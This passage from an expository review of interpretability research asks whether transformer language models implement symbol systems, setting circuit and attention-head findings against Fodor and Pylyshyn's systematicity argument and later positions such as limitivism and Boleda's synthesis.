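| Head | Attends most to the right object | Favours a wrong object | Replacement helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
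| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Of the 40 heads, 28 attended most to the right object in fewer than half of the texts, and five of these favoured a wrong object in more than half. The study sets no threshold for fitting the label and reports only that some heads do not fit it.

Replacing a head helped in at most 18% of cases, so there is little evidence that these heads push the model away from the right answer. The original experiment patched Group A as a whole, and its finding that these heads together carry the object's identity still stands. But that does not show that each head looks up the right object, as a line of a program would. Some may contribute only in certain texts, or add a weak signal that becomes reliable in combination with others.

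The problem also occurs outside this circuit. An earlier study labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 ordinary texts that head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

An automated researcher's agreement with the published labels is also weak support for them. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads and their roles in the circuit for sentences about two people without running any experiments, presumably because the paper was in its training data.

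Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no labels. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They made many such exchanges and calculated how much more alike heads are within a group than between groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups for the box task scored 0.17, compared with −0.24 for random groups, so the published grouping captures a real but loose similarity.

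### Redundant heads and partial circuits

Backup heads can make a head look less important than it is. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, and the model needs an advantage of 2 to choose it. Removing either head alone doesn't change the model's answer, but removing both makes it fail. Kadem and Zheng note that a head's importance in such cases depends on which other heads are present. They describe a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues that removed each of BERT's 144 heads separately and found that most contributed little.

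Redundancy also complicates tests of causal abstraction. If a network stores the carry in two places, changing one copy may leave the answer at 91 because later layers still use the other. Low interchange accuracy does not refute the program, since the experimenter may have changed too little. Removal tests have the same weakness. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated when they removed the two coordinates from Llama.

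A computation can be symbolic even if it keeps several copies of a variable, though a textbook program usually stores only one. It is a greater problem if different copies serve different inputs, because a circuit may then explain one type of prompt and not another. The syllogism circuit, for example, was sufficient for letters but not for false premises. Researchers often find a circuit using a single sentence template, and its accuracy on that template is weak evidence of how much of the model's ordinary behaviour it explains.

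### Which models researchers have examined

The most complete explanations concern the smallest networks, such as the tree-search model, which has 1.2 million parameters. Sutter and colleagues tested their objection on language models with at most 410 million parameters, and Kumon and Yanaka studied models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Researchers have patched Llama models with 70 billion parameters to study abstract variables and lookbacks. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, researchers compared the vectors for different sentences but did not trace a mechanism.

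The strongest current systems are closed, and outside researchers can usually observe only their answers. It is unknown whether these systems contain the same binding markers, pointers and abstract variables.

Extrapolating from smaller models is risky because mechanisms change with size. The four GPT-2 models that Yang and colleagues tested lacked the full set of attention heads for abstract variables that larger models from other families had. Llama-3.1 70B also made fewer of the errors that the "removed" tag predicts than CodeLlama-13B did. A stronger model might follow rules more consistently, or it might combine a larger number of partial mechanisms that together give the right answer on every familiar test.

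## Do the findings make transformers symbol systems?

Researchers can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether a transformer is a symbol system. The dispute began before transformers, as a debate about the human mind. In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with neural networks. Most later positions respond to their argument.

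### What Fodor and Pylyshyn required

A symbol system, which they call "Classical", has to meet two conditions:

1. Its complex representations have parts that are also representations. The meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together.
2. Its processes respond to this structure. For example, a single operation turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P, however complicated P and Q are.

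They illustrate the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" excites another node labelled A. The second writes "A and B" on a tape, which causes it to write A. Both reach the right conclusion, but A is a part of "A and B" only on the tape. The network's labels play no role in its operation, so it would run the same way if its designers changed them. Spreading "A and B" over many neurons doesn't make A a part of it either, unless parts of the pattern also stand for something.

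The definition is otherwise permissive. Fodor and Pylyshyn require explicit symbols but not explicit rules, because a computer's whole program can be hard-wired. They also allow many operations to run at once. A transformer can therefore qualify even though its rules are implicit in its weights, and even if it answers questions about boxes by gathering information in parallel instead of updating a table step by step.

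### The dilemma

Their main argument concerns systematicity. Anyone who understands *John loves the girl* also understands *the girl loves John*. Someone who memorised a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but nobody knows their native language that way. A Classical system explains this link because both thoughts consist of the same parts. A network with unrelated features for "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" does not explain it, because the network could have either feature without the other. This is the same shortcut as learning unrelated vectors for *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*.

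*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting challenge as a dilemma. Given that thought is systematic:

- If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind.
- If it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it is no alternative to the symbolic theory.

In the second case, the network is only the hardware that implements the symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare it to the VAX, a computer of the time. A VAX is also a network of elements that respond when their input crosses a threshold, but a description of its programs would refer to symbols.

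One response is to reject the assumption that networks lack structured representations of their own. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so this could not be the main point of disagreement.

But Fodor and Pylyshyn require more than structure. They want systematicity to follow from the architecture, so that any mind with the right architecture must have it. The transformer architecture does not guarantee this. Li and Webb's networks learned either an abstract rule or a shortcut tied to particular words, depending on their training data.

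McCoy and colleagues make a related point with word2vec, an older method that stores an arbitrary vector for each word in a lookup table. After training, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* reportedly comes close to *queen*. If the training text had never contained *queen*, the vector for *queen* would not fit the pattern, because the method does not require related words to have related vectors. Similarly, a trained transformer could meet both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions without its architecture explaining why.

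### Two opposite conclusions from the same success

One response to the success of neural networks is that symbols have become dispensable. McCoy and colleagues call this view eliminativism. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use the word for a more radical view, that psychology can do without mental representations altogether.) The argument runs as follows:

1. The reason for believing in mental symbols was that systematic, rule-like behaviour seemed impossible without them.
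2. Networks without built-in symbols now show such behaviour.
3. So there is no longer a good reason to believe in them.

A 2026 essay, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, defends a moderate version. It argues that people write symbols down and use them as tools because they find formal reasoning hard, and even professional mathematicians often make mistakes. With practice, it argues, people internalise an approximation of these tools.

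The essay likewise says that the intelligence behind AI's mathematical results lies in intuition and pattern recognition, with symbol systems as useful external aids. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal level. A general-purpose language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years.

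These achievements show that a model need not do all its reasoning in a formal language, but they reveal little about its internal computation. Step 3 also fails if training creates symbols inside the network. The strong version of eliminativism is hard to reconcile with attention heads that mark the roles of random tokens, and with edits that move an adjective from object to subject. The essay's version is compatible with these results if they are internalised approximations of symbolic rules. Evidence that a network follows such rules exactly, even with unfamiliar words and very long inputs, would count against it.

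The opposite conclusion is that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. On this view, the success of transformers vindicates symbolic theories. A network that behaved systematically even though no part of its vectors represented anything would refute this view.

Errors are harder to interpret because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argue, behaviour depends on limited resources as well as on the underlying system. People struggle with the grammatical sentence *the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved* because it strains memory. Some failures of language models fit this explanation. A model that confuses neighbouring entries in the middle of a long list could be running the right procedure with an imprecise memory.

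A strict implementational account is wrong for the "removed" tag in CodeLlama. The tag does not record which box an object has left, and more memory would not prevent the errors this causes, because the model is following a different rule from the one the account assumes.

### Symbols in the limit

McCoy and colleagues reject both conclusions in favour of "limitivism", which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice only approximate them. They reject eliminativism because GPT-OSS usually responds as predicted when researchers edit the fillers and roles in its vectors, which means that symbolic structure plays a causal role. But about one edit in ten fails, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time, so they also reject the implementational view.

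The second part is weaker than the first. An edit can fail because the model is only approximately symbolic, but also because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted their formula imperfectly. The success rate therefore depends on how good their description is as well as on the model. The decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own, which is better evidence that the model is only approximately symbolic.

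McCoy and colleagues do not commit to a particular limit. Candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size, perfect numerical precision and the absence of noise. Limitivism would lose most of its content if models fitted the formula no better as they approached any of these limits.

One reason to expect that outcome is McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that the deviations from symbolic structure may be useful, because they could let a network combine rules with looser statistical knowledge. If so, further training might preserve or even increase the deviations.

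The experiments also provide more direct evidence about Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition than about their second. The experiments describe the structure of the vectors and show that the output depends on it. Future work is needed to establish how the network builds this structure and how later layers process it.

### Boleda's synthesis

Boleda starts from the view that language is both discrete and continuous. English allows *a student is crossing the street* but not *a student are*. *A group of students* can take either *is* or *are*, because *group* is grammatically singular but refers to several people. The difference between *fast* and *swift* follows no firm rule.

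Neural networks can handle both discrete and continuous patterns. The sigmoid, one of the functions that can determine a neuron's output, changes gradually when its input is near zero but stays close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. A neuron's output can therefore be graded or nearly binary. Boleda argues that language models use this flexibility to process much of grammar in a nearly discrete way while representing word meaning more continuously. She sees this as a synthesis of the two traditions.

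She counts processing as near-discrete when a small part of the network has an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. Even a single neuron can meet this criterion. One of her examples is a 2019 study by Bau and colleagues of a translation network that predates transformers. When they changed one neuron's activation at *supported*, the French translation of *the committee supported the efforts of the authorities* switched from past to present tense.

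Meeting this criterion is not enough to make something a symbol in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Like the node labelled "A and B", the tense neuron has an effect and a label but no parts that stand for anything. It could still be an atomic symbol, the smallest unit of a symbol system, but showing this would require evidence that the network combines it with other symbols and that the network's processes respond to the combination.

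The criterion does not guarantee discreteness either. The volume knob on a radio is small, has a causal role and is easy to interpret, yet it varies continuously. Symbols also don't have to be in a small part of a network. When McCoy and colleagues edit a role, they change every number in a vector, and the model still treats the word as having moved. Boleda acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy and offers it as a starting point.

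Her examples also differ in strength. Researchers identified the BERT heads that link possessives to nouns from their attention weights, which do not establish the causal role her criterion requires. The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John is a better example because interventions support its causal role.

Few findings could refute the synthesis, because it allows for everything between discrete and continuous processing. A more testable part is Boleda's observation that evidence for near-discreteness comes overwhelmingly from areas where symbolic theories have done best, such as grammar. This contrast between areas would disappear if researchers found equally compact mechanisms for subtle differences in word meaning.

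Boleda also cites a study of GPT-2 small in which about 90% of attention heads responded to several different properties. She considers the remaining 10% more important, since nothing forces a network to have any single-purpose heads. But the result also shows that such heads are the exception, at least in that model.

### Symbols in the problem and in the training data

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, separate two questions that the older debate often ran together. They draw on the work of David Marr, who distinguished levels at which one can explain a system. The computational level concerns the problem that the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps with which it approximates that solution. (A third level concerns the physical machinery.) Their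 argument can be put in four steps:

1. The classic evidence for symbols in the human mind is behavioural: people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce new sentences without limit and learn from few examples.
2. Neural networks now behave similarly. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
3. Such behaviour is therefore no longer good evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level.
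4. But the networks learned from data that symbolic systems generated, including language, computer code and mathematics. Symbols therefore still help to describe the problem that the networks solve.

The second step is weakest for learning from few examples. Language models train on trillions of words, whereas people learn language from an estimated 10 to 100 million. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

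The third step depends on what happens inside the networks. If interpretability research established that they run symbolic algorithms, their success would no longer show that systematic behaviour is possible without such algorithms, and the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma would apply again. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility. They call for more research on mechanisms and expect the truth to lie somewhere between implementing symbols and eliminating them.

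The fourth step counts natural language as a symbolic system, which Boleda would accept only in part. A network that developed the same abilities without symbolic data would count against the argument. So far, networks trained on as many words as a child hears, or on video recorded from a person's point of view, do not have strong symbolic abilities. That fits the argument, but these networks also had far less data.

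A discrete theory can describe what a network approximates even if the network's internal processing is graded. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a network trained on many artificial languages, all of which obeyed a linguistic theory of syllables. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, compared with 20,000 for a standard network. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, although these took far more examples. The theory's sharp line between possible and impossible languages appeared in the network as a difference in how easily it learned them.

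### A transformer that runs a symbolic program

Most of the evidence so far comes from taking trained networks apart. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, instead wrote a symbolic program and translated it into the weights of a transformer. They therefore know what every connection does. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* explains the program with a task called Swap. One of its prompts has these four parts, in a single line of symbols:

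| Part of the prompt | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Example question | Q B C V D E |
| Example answer | A D E V B C |
| New question | Q F G V J K L |
| Start of the new answer | A |

Q marks the start of a question, A marks the start of an answer, and V separates two strings. In the example, the two strings change places, so the answer to the new question, *F G V J K L*, is *J K L V F G*. An ordinary induction head would fail at the first step because it would match the final A to the earlier A and copy the D that followed it.

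The program first parses the prompt. It labels every symbol with the question or answer to which it belongs and with its role there, such as "first string" or "second string". V must be a separator, because it stays the same in both questions. *B C* and *D E* must be strings that fill roles, because they recur as units in the example's answer. The program then generates the new answer:

| Output so far | How the program finds the next symbol | Next symbol |
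|---|---|---|
| – | The example's answer starts with the second string, which starts with J in the new question | J |
| J | The second string continues | K |
| J K | The second string continues | L |
| J K L | The string is complete, and the separator comes next in the example's answer | V |
| J K L V | The first string comes next, and it starts with F in the new question | F |
| J K L V F | The first string continues | G |

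The program consists of productions, which are rules with a condition and an action. In the transformer, the labels are variables in the residual stream. Queries and keys check the condition, for example by matching "second string, new question", and values carry out the action by copying the content at the matching position. An induction head's operation is enough to continue a string, but moving on to the next string requires matching abstract roles.

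The constructed transformer performs its task perfectly, and the programming language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express anything a computer can compute. This refutes the claim that transformers cannot, in principle, process symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn never doubted that networks could implement Classical machines, and this transformer clearly does so, which places it in the second half of their dilemma.

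The construction does not show that training would find these weights. Smolensky and colleagues say they study what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Training rewards good predictions, and many different sets of weights may produce the same predictions. The constructed network also differs from ordinary transformers in having all-or-nothing attention and no MLPs.

Training has already produced different solutions in some cases. Li and Webb's small transformers solved a related task by rotating vectors, without the retrieval heads found in larger models. Zhao and colleagues' trained models encoded parse trees with far fewer layers than their hand-built parser needed. Smolensky and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Friedman and colleagues trained a similarly discrete transformer, which learned simple tasks but struggled with long inputs.

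Researchers can still use a construction to decide what to look for. If a trained model solved Swap this way, an experimenter should be able to make it answer *F G V J K L* by exchanging the labels "first string" and "second string" in the new question.

### Structured statistics?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that trained language models manipulate symbols. The sceptic's first premise, from Fodor and Pylyshyn, is that a symbol must make the same contribution wherever it occurs. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is guaranteed only if *slower than* has the same meaning each time, not merely a similar one.

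The second premise is that many mechanisms in language models are similar, but not identical, across cases. For example, information about a filler transfers less well between a sentence about people and one about things than between two sentences of the same kind. The syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium is sufficient for syllogisms that use letters as terms, but not for ones that contain false statements about pilots.

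Finally, text is full of grammatical and logical structure, so any system that predicts text well will reflect that structure. The sceptic concludes that researchers have found detailed statistics about structured data, and that calling them symbols adds nothing.

The best reply is that "statistics" describes how a model learned but leaves open what it now computes. The same training objective could produce either a table of word combinations or a mechanism that marks roles and retrieves whatever fills them. Swapping two markers should swap the answers only if the model uses markers, and a table of familiar combinations would not help with random tokens. The experiments on binding IDs and ABA patterns support the role-marking mechanism.

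If the sceptic's "structured statistics" includes roles and fillers that an experimenter can separate and recombine, the remaining disagreement with McCoy and colleagues is mostly about terminology. Otherwise, the sceptic needs another explanation of why the interventions work.

A model is sometimes right to be sensitive to particular words. One that accepts *a group of students are* but rejects *a student are* has learned something true about English. People are also inexact. Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge interferes with human judgments of logical validity, and *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* suggests that adults who learn something new may generalise it systematically only 70% to 90% of the time. But this similarity does not make language models symbolic, because one could equally conclude, as the essay does, that human thought is not classically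 symbolic either.

The sceptic's case is stronger for new fillers, because nearly all the interventions use words that the model has already seen in many roles. To settle the question, an experiment could teach a model a new noun only as a subject, then test whether the model understands it as an object and whether the usual interventions can move it into that role. Failure would suggest that the roles are regularities among familiar combinations, as the sceptic claims. If both tests succeeded for many new nouns, the sceptic's explanation would be hard to maintain.
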